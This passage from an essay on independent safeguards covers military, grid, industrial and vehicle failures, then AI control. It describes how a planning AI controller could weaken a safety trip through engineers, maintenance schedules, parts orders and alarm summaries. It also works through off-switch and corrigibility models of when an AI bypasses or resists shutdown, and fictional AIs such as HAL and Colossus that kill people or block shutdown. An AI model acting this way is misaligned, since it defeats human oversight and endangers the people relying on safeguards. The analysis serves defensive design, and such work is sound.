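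According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, Patriot had classified one of the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report noted that US Central Command found the crew who fired on the Tornado believed they were defending themselves and had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The crew's decision was therefore correct by the rules and the information they had, but that information was wrong.

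Friendly aircraft carry a transponder that answers a coded radio challenge. A missing answer can mean that the aircraft is an enemy or that its transponder is broken. Central Command attributed the loss of the Tornado to a faulty transponder. A British defence ministry report also pointed to inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that might have identified the aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that the identification system had performed very poorly throughout the campaign, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

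The number of friendly aircraft made even rare errors dangerous. Allied aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles. About 60 batteries were watching, and they may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so two million times and wrongly fired once in every million, that error rate would look excellent in any trial. But it would still produce two shootdowns, so two of the eleven targets fired on would be friendly.

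In 2003 the air-defence system worked largely automatically, and the U.S. Army had trained its operators to trust the software. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the identification system, sharing more data between air-defence systems, giving returning aircraft safe corridors and letting operators control more of what a battery does. The Army later reported changes to hardware, software and tactics.

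More human control is a limited remedy. The Board accepted that a heavy missile attack would require automatic operation, since people could not approve every shot in time. Patriot had also done its main job well, engaging all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas, none of which caused any damage. Operators also need practice at judging what they see. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing saying that, after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, control officers had lost some of the skills needed to track everything in the air. Return corridors depend less on split-second judgement, but they protect only aircraft that stay inside them, and an enemy who learned of one could use it too.

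### The Iberian blackout

A protective device can measure correctly, act as its owner intended and still make things worse for everyone else, as happened on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate.

High voltage damages electrical equipment, so generators have protection that disconnects them when the voltage gets too high. Many generators also help to hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power in an alternating-current grid that flows back and forth without doing useful work. When such a generator disconnects, the grid loses that help and the voltage rises, which can cause the next generator's protection to act. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, gives the sequence:

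| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | the frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | all alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first three groups came to about 2,000 megawatts. Spain then lost its entire load of 25,638 megawatts, according to the trade publication Digital Substation, and took 16 hours to restore it.

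Whether such a cascade continues depends on how much each disconnection raises the voltage. Suppose ten solar plants are set to trip at limits 1 kilovolt apart, from 436 to 445 kilovolts, and each trips exactly at its limit. When the voltage reaches 436, the first plant disconnects. If each disconnection adds half a kilovolt, the voltage rises to 436.5 and the cascade ends. If each adds 1.5 kilovolts, the voltage rises to 437.5 and the second plant trips. That raises it to 439, which trips two more, and the cascade continues until all ten have disconnected.

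Some of the trips in Spain were wrong even when judged by local conditions. The panel found that many protection settings differed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Spain also allowed its highest-voltage network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators disconnected.

The protective disconnections turned an existing voltage problem into a collapse. The panel names no single root cause. Conventional power stations did not control the voltage effectively, and many wind and solar plants were not set up to respond to it at all. Grid operators had to manually connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some earlier, when the voltage was low, and about 42 per cent of the reactors' capacity was still unconnected at 12:32.

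Another safeguard, automatic load shedding, then operated in both countries. It cuts off some customers to restore the balance when a shortfall in generation lowers the frequency. The panel concluded that it could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage. It may have raised the voltage slightly, because lines that carry less power tend to run at a higher voltage.

The panel recommends reviewing protection settings, making more generators respond to voltage and updating the automatic defence plans to deal with fast voltage changes. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, its official page on the investigation, says the technology for this already exists. Higher voltage limits or short delays would let generators stay connected through a brief rise, but these changes can't go very far because the protection prevents high voltage from damaging equipment. Controlling the voltage before protection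 has to trip is therefore the more important remedy. Changing the settings may also be slow, because the units that disconnected included small ones, such as household solar panels, that no central operator can easily adjust.

### False alarms and bypasses

A safeguard that often acts when it isn't needed can leave a plant unprotected, because people bypass it. Suppose the vessel's trip stops the plant needlessly six times a year, and staff bypass it for five days each time while they look for the fault. The vessel then has no working trip for 30 days a year, or 8 per cent of the time, which is about nine times the 0.0088 chance that a dormant fault would make the trip miss a demand.

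A safeguard can be bypassed without a switch or a jumper wire. At Buncefield, the depot kept using Tank 912 for almost three months in 2004 after staff knew that its previous high-level switch was broken, and it ran another busy petrol tank without one for at least nine months. In the Saudi plant that TRITON infected, someone had left a key in the wrong position. Uber's one-second pause was also a kind of bypass, and it took effect only when the software detected an emergency.

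Uber had reason to worry about needless braking. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle rear-ended the test car. These collisions suggest that stopping suddenly in traffic can get a car hit from behind, though the NTSB does not attribute them to false alarms.

The most effective remedy is to make false alarms rarer, for example with voting transmitters. For the bypasses that remain, a plant can set a time limit on each one, show it on the control-room screen and require a named person to approve it. While the trip is out of service, someone can stand at a separate pressure gauge, ready to close a valve by hand, which is weaker protection than the trip but much better than none.

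Such rules work only if someone enforces them. The Buncefield site had an electronic log for defects, but the supervisors didn't use it properly, and the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge on Tank 912 was sticking. Staff also believed that slowing two of the three incoming pipelines could lead to a penalty for the company. If a rule automatically took a tank out of service once its safeguard had been broken for a fixed time, a supervisor wouldn't have to make that decision under pressure. Managers would still have to accept the lost production.

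### When safeguards get in each other's way

Independence makes a safeguard harder to disable, but it can also leave the safeguard with no information about what other systems are doing. The Defense Science Board wrote that a Patriot battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone", and the link to its own headquarters was sometimes weak. Friendly forces could also misidentify a battery. The pilot of an American F-16 mistook one for an enemy missile site and fired on it, though nobody was hurt.

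Safeguards can also interfere with each other even when each one works. At Buncefield, someone pressed the fire alarm button, which sounded the alarm and started the pump for the firefighting water. A spark from the pump's start probably ignited the petrol vapour around it. The designers had planned for a fire, when starting the pump would have been right, but it was dangerous while the vapour was still unburnt.

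Engineers can reduce such conflicts without connecting the safeguards. They can agree in advance on staggered voltage settings, return corridors or a priority rule for the brakes, and each device can then follow its part of the plan alone. This keeps most of the independence, but it covers only the situations the planners thought of. Spain and Portugal, for example, had coordinated their load shedding in advance for a shortage of generation.

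A live data link can cover more situations, but the risk depends on which messages it carries. Accepting only signals that trigger the safeguard, as the vessel does, doesn't solve the problem for a Patriot battery or a generator. The most useful message for them is often "don't act", and if that message is wrong, it can block a necessary action. Designers can limit the damage by making the message expire quickly, or by letting it delay the action but not cancel it. Some risk remains when acting and failing to act are both dangerous.

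### Relying on the backup

The COMAH Competent Authority found that staff at Buncefield relied more on the high-level switch because of problems with the gauge, and more on the gauge because the switch was often not working. One supervisor asked for a backup switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable, though repairing them would have reduced the need for one.

The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times in the three and a half months before the explosion, about once a week. If only one in ten of those failures happened while the tank was filling and nobody was watching, the switch would be needed about five times a year. Even a switch that worked 99 times in 100 would then let the tank overflow about once in 20 years, compared with once in 1,000 years if it were needed only once a decade. Neglecting the main system can therefore cancel most of the protection that the backup adds.

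Uber's backup was a human operator, and NTSB gives her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, with Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. NTSB calculates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the impact. But it also cites research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, and that they get worse as the system gets better. The car had driven that route many times under software control, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

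Uber had made the operator's task harder by cutting the crew of each car from two people to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras facing the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, although its few checks over 11 months caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. Reviewing the recordings would have served the same purpose as a proof test, since an inattentive operator, like a seized valve, may cause no visible trouble until needed.

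Afterwards, Uber went back to two people per car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. These measures make distraction easier to catch, but a camera only detects where someone is looking. A person can watch the road and still be slow to notice that the software has made a mistake, so the operator can't replace the car's factory-installed automatic braking.

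For equipment, the remedy is to record every demand on a safeguard, and every fault that could have caused one, as a failure of the main system. Managers can then require the equipment to come out of service after a set number of failures. A cross-check can also expose a bad sensor before the backup has to act. Later versions of the Buncefield gauge could raise an alarm if the reading stayed still while petrol was flowing in. On the night of the explosion, such an alarm could have sounded soon after the gauge stuck, more than two hours before the tank overflowed.

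## Does the argument hold for an AI that can plan?

At Buncefield, the stuck gauge and the disabled high-level switch had different causes and coincided by chance. A main controller that pursues goals and can model the plant, including its safeguards, could make such faults coincide, even without being hostile. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently looking for answers to their test tasks. On the example vessel, an AI trained to maximise output might learn that the plant produces more when the high-pressure trip acts less often.

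All four premises of the case for a separate safeguard still hold when the controller can plan, since a bad plan can create a demand on the safeguard just as a stuck transmitter can. But the controller may now have a reason to weaken the trip, and the calculations in earlier sections do not account for that.

### Failures by chance and by choice

Engineers usually treat the share of failures that disable several systems together as a fixed number. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) uses a scoring method for nuclear plants. An analyst grades a design in eight categories, adds up the points and divides by 51,000 to get the share, which ranges from 0.1 per cent if every grade is the best to 30 per cent if every grade is the worst. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on the Large Hadron Collider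 and its underground experiments, similarly assigns a probability to one mechanism defeating two barriers at once.

A fixed number is reasonable for wax, wear and badly adjusted test gauges. Suppose the vessel's controller and trip share five weaknesses, and each accounts for 1 per cent of dangerous controller failures. The earlier formula then gives an accident about once in 170 years. If engineers remove four of the weaknesses, the interval grows to about 500 years. But a controller that searches for a way past the trip needs only one weakness. If it can find and use the fifth, removing the other four does little more than delay an accident.

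If technicians take the trip out of service for one day a year, a random demand has a 1 in 365 chance of falling on that day, but a controller that can predict the day can make the chance much higher. The plant can remove this opportunity by putting a conventional control loop in charge of the inlet whenever the trip is out of service.

*Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) finds the same difference between safety and security work in general: an intelligent adversary makes outcomes much harder to predict. A designer therefore has no sound basis for choosing a shared fraction for an AI that can plan. The formula still works for random faults, but for deliberate interference the designer has to show that the AI has no path to affect the trip, not just that a failure is improbable.

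### Paths through staff and suppliers

Cutting the cables between the AI and the trip blocks only some of these paths, because an AI that runs a plant may also advise its engineers, plan its maintenance and order its parts.

| The AI's ordinary work | How it could weaken the trip | What would close the path |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends operating limits | engineers raise the trip point on its advice | engineers set the trip point only from the vessel's design records |
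| Schedules maintenance | the trip's proof test slips by months | safety staff keep the test dates in a separate calendar |
| Orders spare parts | the trip gets a transmitter with the wrong range | safety staff order and check the trip's parts |
| Summarises alarms | nobody hears that the trip has a fault | the trip has its own warning lamp in the control room |

All four could happen through an honest mistake by the AI, so the remedies are worth having even if the AI never plans anything.

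In an opinion piece, Vinayak Godse, who heads the Data Security Council of India, explains why these paths may matter more than before. Different specialists have usually held the knowledge of an industrial process, its control system and its security. A current AI model can read the engineering diagrams, manuals, control programs and plant records together, and can also learn what the operators watch. Godse gives no test results and is writing about outside attackers, but a plant might give its own AI controller the same documents to help it do its job.

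The trip's outgoing messages can also create a risk. Telling an ordinary controller that the trip is out of service is harmless and often useful, but the same message would show a controller that can plan when the vessel is unprotected. The trip could send that message only to the staff. Whatever the designers do, the AI will still have some influence over the staff, because people who work beside it every day will hear its recommendations and may come to trust them.

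### Why physical limits carry over best

The relief valve on the vessel is the hardest safeguard for an AI to get around, because raising the pressure pushes the valve open and there is no separate reading to falsify. Some steam turbines have a similar device against excessive speed. The spinning shaft throws a spring-loaded bolt outwards, and at a set speed the bolt strikes a latch that shuts off the steam. A hardwired electrical trip has a few more parts that can fail, but no program that anyone could change.

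The US Department of Energy promotes this kind of protection under the name cyber-informed engineering. Its *Engineering a Cyber-Informed Energy Infrastructure* (2024) describes the approach as using engineering design to provide deterministic controls, meaning ones with a predictable effect, that reduce the damage a cyber attack can do. Engineers assume that an attacker may get into the control system, then ask what the attacker could make the equipment do. The same question applies if the trouble comes from the AI in the control system.

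Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, sort these engineered controls into three kinds:

- **Direct replacement** swaps digital logic for a physical mechanism. On the vessel, a spring-loaded regulator could take over the job of the control loop.
- **Redundancy mechanisms** add a physical device beside the digital one. A pressure switch wired straight to the shutdown valve could close it without the trip's logic.
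- **Boundary mechanisms** set a physical limit beyond the digital ones, as the relief valve does.

Lampe and Gold argue that a dangerous outcome depends on the measured quantity, how far the equipment can move it and the strength of whatever contains it. On the vessel, these are the pressure, the inlet valve and the steel wall. An engineer can improve the second or third without predicting what the controller will do. If the vessel drew its gas from a supply that never exceeded 9 bar, no command to the inlet valve could burst it. Lampe and Gold also suggest considering motor drives that technicians configure with switches on the casing, because changing those settings requires physical access.

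However, engineers normally size physical limits for failures they consider credible. Suppose the vessel had three inlets, and the relief valve could cope with one of them stuck fully open. If each inlet valve sticks open on one day in 1,000, independently of the others, all three will be stuck together on only one day in a billion. Few engineers would pay for a bigger relief valve to cover that. But an AI that controls all three valves can open them with a single set of commands. According to a report from Idaho National Laboratory, which helps to run the department's programme, traditional hazard analysis often falls short in identifying cyber threats. If an AI is the controller, the relief valve should cope with everything the AI can command at once.

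Lampe and Gold also acknowledge that engineered controls are hard to apply widely because engineers often design each one for a specific situation. They count some protective rules inside the controller's program as engineered controls, but note that these remain vulnerable to an attack on the program's logic. Such rules are a poor defence against an AI that runs the program or can rewrite it.

### Harms without a trip point

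Excess pressure is easy to guard against because pressure is a single quantity that becomes dangerous above a known value, whatever the cause. Much of the harm that an AI could do through software can't be measured this way. An AI with access to a company's computers could leak its data, make fraudulent payments or install faulty software on thousands of machines. An email that sends a trade secret to a competitor may be the same size as one that sends an invoice to a customer. Telling them apart requires judging what they mean, which usually takes another learned system, and that system has the weaknesses of learned runtime monitors.

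Designers can instead measure how long data would take to leave. Suppose hardware limits the company's outgoing link to 1 megabit a second. Copying a 50-gigabyte customer database would then take more than four and a half days, which gives staff a chance to notice. But a 100-byte encryption key would get out in less than a millisecond, and a limit low enough to stop it would also stop every useful message.

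Money is easier to limit because it can be counted. A bank could refuse to pay out more than £10,000 a day from a company's account, whatever the company's AI requested. This is close to a real trip, since the limit is a number and the bank's computer is separate from the AI. A controller that can plan could stay just below the limit each day and lose the company over £3.6 million in a year, so the bank would also need a monthly or yearly limit.

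Software harms often lack a safe state as well. Cutting the company's internet connection stops further leaks but doesn't recover data already leaked. Where no safeguard can detect the harm in time, people have to rely more on limiting the AI's access beforehand and on the AI accepting correction.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple mathematical model to study when an AI has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The AI aims to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure whether the action it is considering would help. It can act at once without asking the human, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the switch.

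Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

A human who always judges correctly allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. Deferring to that human is worth:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The AI therefore does better by deferring, because the human's decision tells it something it didn't know. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad:

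0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−10) × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring and acting are equally good when 6 − 10e = 2, or e = 0.4. If the human is wrong more often than that, the AI serves the human better by bypassing the switch. At e = 0.5, the human's decisions are no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth only 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

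The result depends heavily on how confident the AI is. If an action is worth +10 when good and −10 when bad, and the AI thinks it is more likely good, then deferring to the human is better than acting only if the human's error rate is lower than the AI's estimate of the probability that the action is bad.

| AI's estimate that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
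|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | any error at all |

An overconfident AI is therefore dangerous even if its goals are good. Suppose the operator is wrong one time in ten, and the action has a 60 per cent chance of being good, but the AI estimates the chance at 95 per cent. The AI will bypass the operator and achieve an average value of 2, when deferring would have achieved 5. Making the AI extremely uncertain is not a good solution either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an AI that is more uncertain than the evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from.

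A single error rate fits this example because the two outcomes are equally large. In the original model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which would give the AI more reason to defer on important decisions.

The game shows that uncertainty about what people want can give an AI a reason not to resist being switched off. But it assumes that the AI's goal is to benefit the human, which designers find hard to guarantee. It also assumes that asking the human has no drawbacks and that the AI makes only one decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, in the game, the human is the AI's only source of information about the goal. If there were other sources, the AI might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

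*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In one example, an AI helps someone delete files with a piece of code. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

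| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should refuse on version 1.0, where the average result is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. This gives an overall average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The AI therefore bypasses the switch even though the person reasons perfectly and both want the same thing.

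The difference in knowledge is likely to be larger in a plant, where an AI may follow hundreds of readings while the operator looks at a few screens. Garber and colleagues show that the AI can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it has observed. But allowing only limited communication, or giving the human somewhat more information, can make the AI defer less. A short summary on a screen may therefore not restore the AI's incentive to defer.

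A similar calculation could apply to an automatic trip. If the vessel's trip often stops the plant for no reason, an AI that values production has more to gain from avoiding it, much as staff have more reason to bypass it. Reducing spurious trips would weaken that incentive. But the trip still has to work if the AI calculates that avoiding it is worthwhile, so its designers can't count on the AI's cooperation.

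### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked in *Corrigibility* (2015) what it would take to build a corrigible AI, meaning one that cooperates with correction even when its goals are wrong. Such an AI would tolerate or help with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and would not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It would repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and make sure that any systems it built could be corrected too.

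Researchers have studied a simple case in which an AI has a shutdown button and pursues whichever option gives it the highest expected score. Suppose it expects a score of 10 for continuing to work. If its designers award it 4 for shutting down when the button is pressed, it gains by preventing anyone from pressing it. If they award it 15, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming.

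One proposed solution, utility indifference, adjusts the award so that the AI expects the same score either way:

score if pressed = shutdown score + (expected score if not pressed − expected shutdown score)

The AI then has no reason to give up anything to prevent or cause a press in the simple cases above. But Soares and colleagues found two serious flaws. One is that an AI writing the software for new construction machinery would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey the shutdown button, because the adjustment compensates the AI for any loss.

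The AI may also use the button to avoid bad news. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press rises to 10. The formula then awards it 10 on average after a press as well, so the AI would build the arm.

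Soares and colleagues concluded that no known proposal met all their conditions, and later researchers have tried other approaches. Thornley's *The shutdown problem* proposes an AI with incomplete preferences, which would have no preference between a shorter and a longer running time. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes making shutdown the AI's goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) considers whether ordinary training could produce corrigibility by rewarding deference, though this might fail in situations unlike those in training. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets a narrower target, requiring suitable behaviour only in specified circumstances. It also drops the rule against causing a shutdown request, since an AI about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it.

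Soares and colleagues also think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot", because an AI more intelligent than people might find a way around limits that looked secure. This is a good reason not to treat a safeguard as a substitute for a well-designed AI, but the relief valve is still needed because even a perfectly corrigible AI would overfill the vessel if its transmitter stuck. Soares and colleagues also point out that simple programs are easy to stop. The problem arises only when an AI can consider options such as disabling the button, which a small network trained only to position a valve cannot do.

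### How much reach can an AI lose and still be useful?

Many engineers treat limiting an AI's reach as a practical design problem. Steffenson, in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, argues that operators can prevent the worst failures from being caused by any digital attack, and that they don't have to disconnect everything to do so. He manages research on this subject at Idaho National Laboratory, so he has an interest in the approach. He also argues that redesigning a plant is largely a one-time cost, while the cost of defending its networks keeps rising.

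Steffenson was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. If that claim is right, it is doubtful that software alone can contain such a model. Laboratories still depend heavily on software for containment, and even the extra network controls OpenAI added after the July 2026 incident are software settings.

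The opposing view is that an AI isolated well enough to be safe would be of little use. An AI can help people only by affecting what happens outside its computer. Even an AI that had no network connection and could only answer questions could do harm, because people might act on a wrong or manipulative answer. An AI that writes software also needs code libraries and somewhere to test its work, and OpenAI gave a similar reason for allowing its agents some access to outside packages. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly found that stronger incentives to accept oversight can reduce an AI's value, although their model concerns the AI's uncertainty and not its isolation.

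Each view is right about a different kind of work. The AI on the vessel needs only a few readings and one valve, and engineers can list the ways that valve could cause serious harm. A mechanical stop might slightly reduce the plant's output at busy times. A general assistant that handles a company's email, accounts and software could cause harm in far more ways than anyone can list, and isolating it completely would make it much less useful.

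The company can still isolate its defences against particular harms. It can have the bank enforce payment limits, and keep a recent copy of its data on disks disconnected from the network. If the AI deleted or corrupted the company's files, staff could restore them from those disks. The disks would not protect against a leak, so the company would also have to decide which secrets the AI should never be able to read.

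## How does fiction use defences that the central computer does not control?

A story in which one computer controls everything can end quickly, because the characters have no way to resist it. Novelists, film-makers and game designers therefore often leave a defence outside the computer's control. It may save the characters, be missing when they need it, or harm them. Stories can't show how reliable a safeguard is, since the author decides whether it works. They can still depict good or bad engineering, and one film had a documented effect on American policy.

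### Isolation that limits a stronger enemy

In the television miniseries *Battlestar Galactica* (2003), robots called Cylons attack twelve human colonies and destroy nearly all of their warships almost without resistance. A Cylon agent who looks human has hidden a backdoor in the navigation program that most of the ships and fighters use, and the Cylons use this backdoor to switch them off. The Galactica, an old warship about to become a museum, survives. Its commander, William Adama, has never allowed anyone to network its computers.

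The isolation lets the writers give the Cylons overwhelming power and still have a story to tell. It is also mostly sound engineering, but the diversity of the ship's fighters protects the crew as much as the air gap does. The newer fighters use the infected navigation program, so the Cylons disable them even though they fly from a ship without a network. The crew then fight with older fighters from the museum display, which don't have the program.

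The miniseries barely covers the drawbacks of isolation, but the second season (2005) begins with one. The Galactica loses the civilian ships it is protecting, and its separate computers are too slow to work out where they went. The acting commander ignores Adama's standing orders and has the computers networked behind several firewalls. The Cylons break through one firewall after another while the calculation runs. The crew finish the calculation and disconnect the network, but a virus remains, cuts the ship's power and causes trouble for several more episodes.

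That is a believable account of how a short connection can do lasting damage. Real designers would have kept a spare group of computers for large calculations, with no link to power, doors or weapons, and wiped them after use. They would also have worried about sabotage by people, which no air gap could prevent. One of the Galactica's pilots, a Cylon who doesn't know she is one, plants explosives in the ship's water tanks.

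In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), the AI is the one that has to get past the defences. By law, every AI is wired to a device that can destroy it if it tries to make itself more intelligent. One character compares the device to a shotgun fixed to the AI's forehead. An AI called Wintermute wants to merge with another AI, but a hardware lock prevents it. The lock opens only when someone speaks a password at a terminal in an orbiting villa, and Wintermute is designed so that it cannot know the password.

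The lock gives Gibson's plot a physical journey, because Wintermute has to recruit a hacker, a bodyguard and others to break into the villa. Without the lock, it would have no use for human characters. The lock is a good safeguard in one respect, since no amount of intelligence lets Wintermute open it directly, but the people around it are the weakness. Wintermute hires some, deceives others and kills three police officers who come to stop the plan. A member of the family that owns the AI finally gives up the password under pressure, and the destructive device never fires.

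A device that works only after an investigator notices something is more like an off switch than an automatic trip. Real designers would have looked for a trigger that needs no judgement, such as the AI exceeding a cap on its computing power or on the money it can pay out. They would probably also have split the password between two people in different places, so that threatening one would not be enough.

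### One computer for the doors and the fences

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), a computer called HAL runs a spacecraft bound for Jupiter. It controls the doors, the small repair pods and the life support of three crew members in hibernation. HAL predicts that an antenna unit will fail, but the two astronauts who are awake find nothing wrong with it, and an identical computer on Earth concludes that HAL has made a mistake. HAL reads the astronauts' lips through a window as they discuss disconnecting it. It then kills one of them, turns off the life support of the sleeping crew, and refuses to let the other astronaut, Dave Bowman, back into the ship.

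The middle of *2001: A Space Odyssey* depends on Bowman being completely alone, so Kubrick gives HAL control of almost everything on the ship. He leaves two things outside HAL's control so that the story can continue. Bowman gets back in through an emergency airlock that he can work by hand, and he shuts HAL down by pulling out its memory modules one at a time.

In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the astronauts plan to disconnect HAL's higher functions, leave the simple automatic systems running, and continue the mission under the control of a computer on Earth. This is a sensible fallback, because removing a ship's only controller would be as dangerous as keeping it. Checking HAL's results against an identical computer on Earth is a more doubtful safeguard, because identical computers can share a mistake, as they did on Ariane 5.

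The worst omission is separate life support for the sleepers. Real designers would have given each hibernation chamber its own simple controller, which could send reports to HAL but not accept commands from it. If a chamber lost contact with HAL, it would keep working, and its own alarm would wake somebody. The designers would also have put a manual release on the outside of every door and a power switch for HAL somewhere HAL couldn't lock.

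A similar weakness endangers a whole island in *Jurassic Park*, Michael Crichton's novel (1990) and Steven Spielberg's film (1993). One computer system runs the electric fences around the park's dinosaurs. A programmer, Dennis Nedry, shuts down the security systems so that he can steal embryos, and a tyrannosaur escapes through an unpowered fence. In the film, Nedry leaves the velociraptor fence on, but it loses power when the chief engineer restarts the whole system to undo Nedry's changes. Somebody then has to reach a distant shed on foot to turn the power back on.

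In the novel, the restart seems to succeed, but it has restored only the auxiliary power, which is too weak for the fences. The staff don't realise this until the generator is running out of fuel. This version is more realistic, because the screens are working again and nobody checks the fences they are supposed to control.

Because the park is centrally controlled, one petty theft endangers everyone on the island. An electric fence is also a poor main barrier because it stops working when the power fails. Zoos generally hold dangerous animals with walls, moats and thick glass, and add electric wire as a second deterrent. If the park had to use electric fences, each should have had its own power supply, battery and local low-voltage alarm. The engineer should also have got everyone indoors before restarting anything.

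The novel also has a good example of a badly designed monitor. Cameras count the animals, and the computer reports that all 238 are present. A visiting mathematician asks the staff to have the computer search for more than 238, and it finds 292. The extra 54 had hatched in the wild. The designers had worried only about losing animals, so the program stopped counting when it reached the expected number.

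Two more defences in the park need no computer. The geneticists made every animal female and unable to produce lysine, a nutrient the animals must then get from food. Nothing Nedry does can disable either defence, but both fail. Some animals change sex because the geneticists filled gaps in their DNA with frog DNA. Escaped animals appear to get lysine from crops on the mainland. The same team designed the animals and these defences, and its mistakes about the animals undermined both defences.

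### Defences that nobody can call off

Kubrick's earlier film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) is about a defence designed to be beyond anyone's control. An American general goes mad and sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then reveals a doomsday machine that will respond automatically to any nuclear attack. Smith, in *Russia's Doomsday Machine was real*, quotes the ambassador's description of fifty hundred-megaton bombs that would surround the earth with a radioactive cloud for 93 years. The machine will also fire if anyone tries to disarm it.

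The machine gives the film a deadline, the moment when the first bomber reaches its target. It also removes the usual way out of a political crisis, because the American president and the Soviet premier can't stop the war even though both want to. There is some logic to the machine, since an enemy may not believe a threat of retaliation that would also kill the people making it, and a machine would retaliate automatically. But the Soviet leaders have kept it secret and planned to announce it the following week, so it hasn't deterred anyone.

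The greater engineering problem is the spurious trip, because one false alarm from the doomsday machine would end human life. If the machine averaged one false alarm every 1,000 years, the chance of at least one within 50 years would be about 5 per cent. Nobody could run a full proof test of the machine either.

A smaller safeguard in the film does just as much harm. To keep the enemy from sending false orders, the bombers' radios ignore any message without a secret prefix. Only the mad general knows the prefix, so the radios also block the real order to turn back. His aide works it out, and the surviving bombers turn back, except for one that can't receive the order because a missile has wrecked its receiver. Real designers would have asked what the crew should do if the receiver failed. If the crew had needed a second order to continue past a later point, they would have turned back by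 default.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), a film of a novel by D. F. Jones, the United States gives a computer called Colossus sole control of its nuclear missiles. To protect it from sabotage, the designers seal it inside a mountain with its own power supply and a barrier of lethal radiation. Colossus joins forces with a Soviet counterpart, and the two fire missiles when their governments cut the connection between them. Each protective measure makes sense against a foreign enemy, but together they prevent anyone from shutting Colossus down. The designers should have isolated a safeguard against the computer instead of the computer itself.

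Colossus's creators later try to disable the warheads secretly during routine maintenance. The missiles are the right place for a safeguard, but Colossus is already watching and responds by detonating warheads in their silos. A lock at each silo that a crew had to open by hand would have worked if the designers had installed it before switching Colossus on.

In Crichton's 1969 novel *The Andromeda Strain*, which Robert Wise filmed in 1971, scientists study a deadly organism from space in an underground laboratory. If the organism escapes containment, a nuclear device will destroy the laboratory within minutes unless one man, the surgeon Mark Hall, stops it with a key. The device is meant to contain the organism, but the team discovers that the organism grows by absorbing energy, so the explosion would feed it and spread it. The organism then eats through a seal, and the countdown begins.

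Hall is on the wrong side of a sealed door and has to climb to a place where his key will work. On the way, he must get past automatic weapons that the designers installed to stop escaping laboratory animals, so one safeguard endangers the only person who can cancel another.

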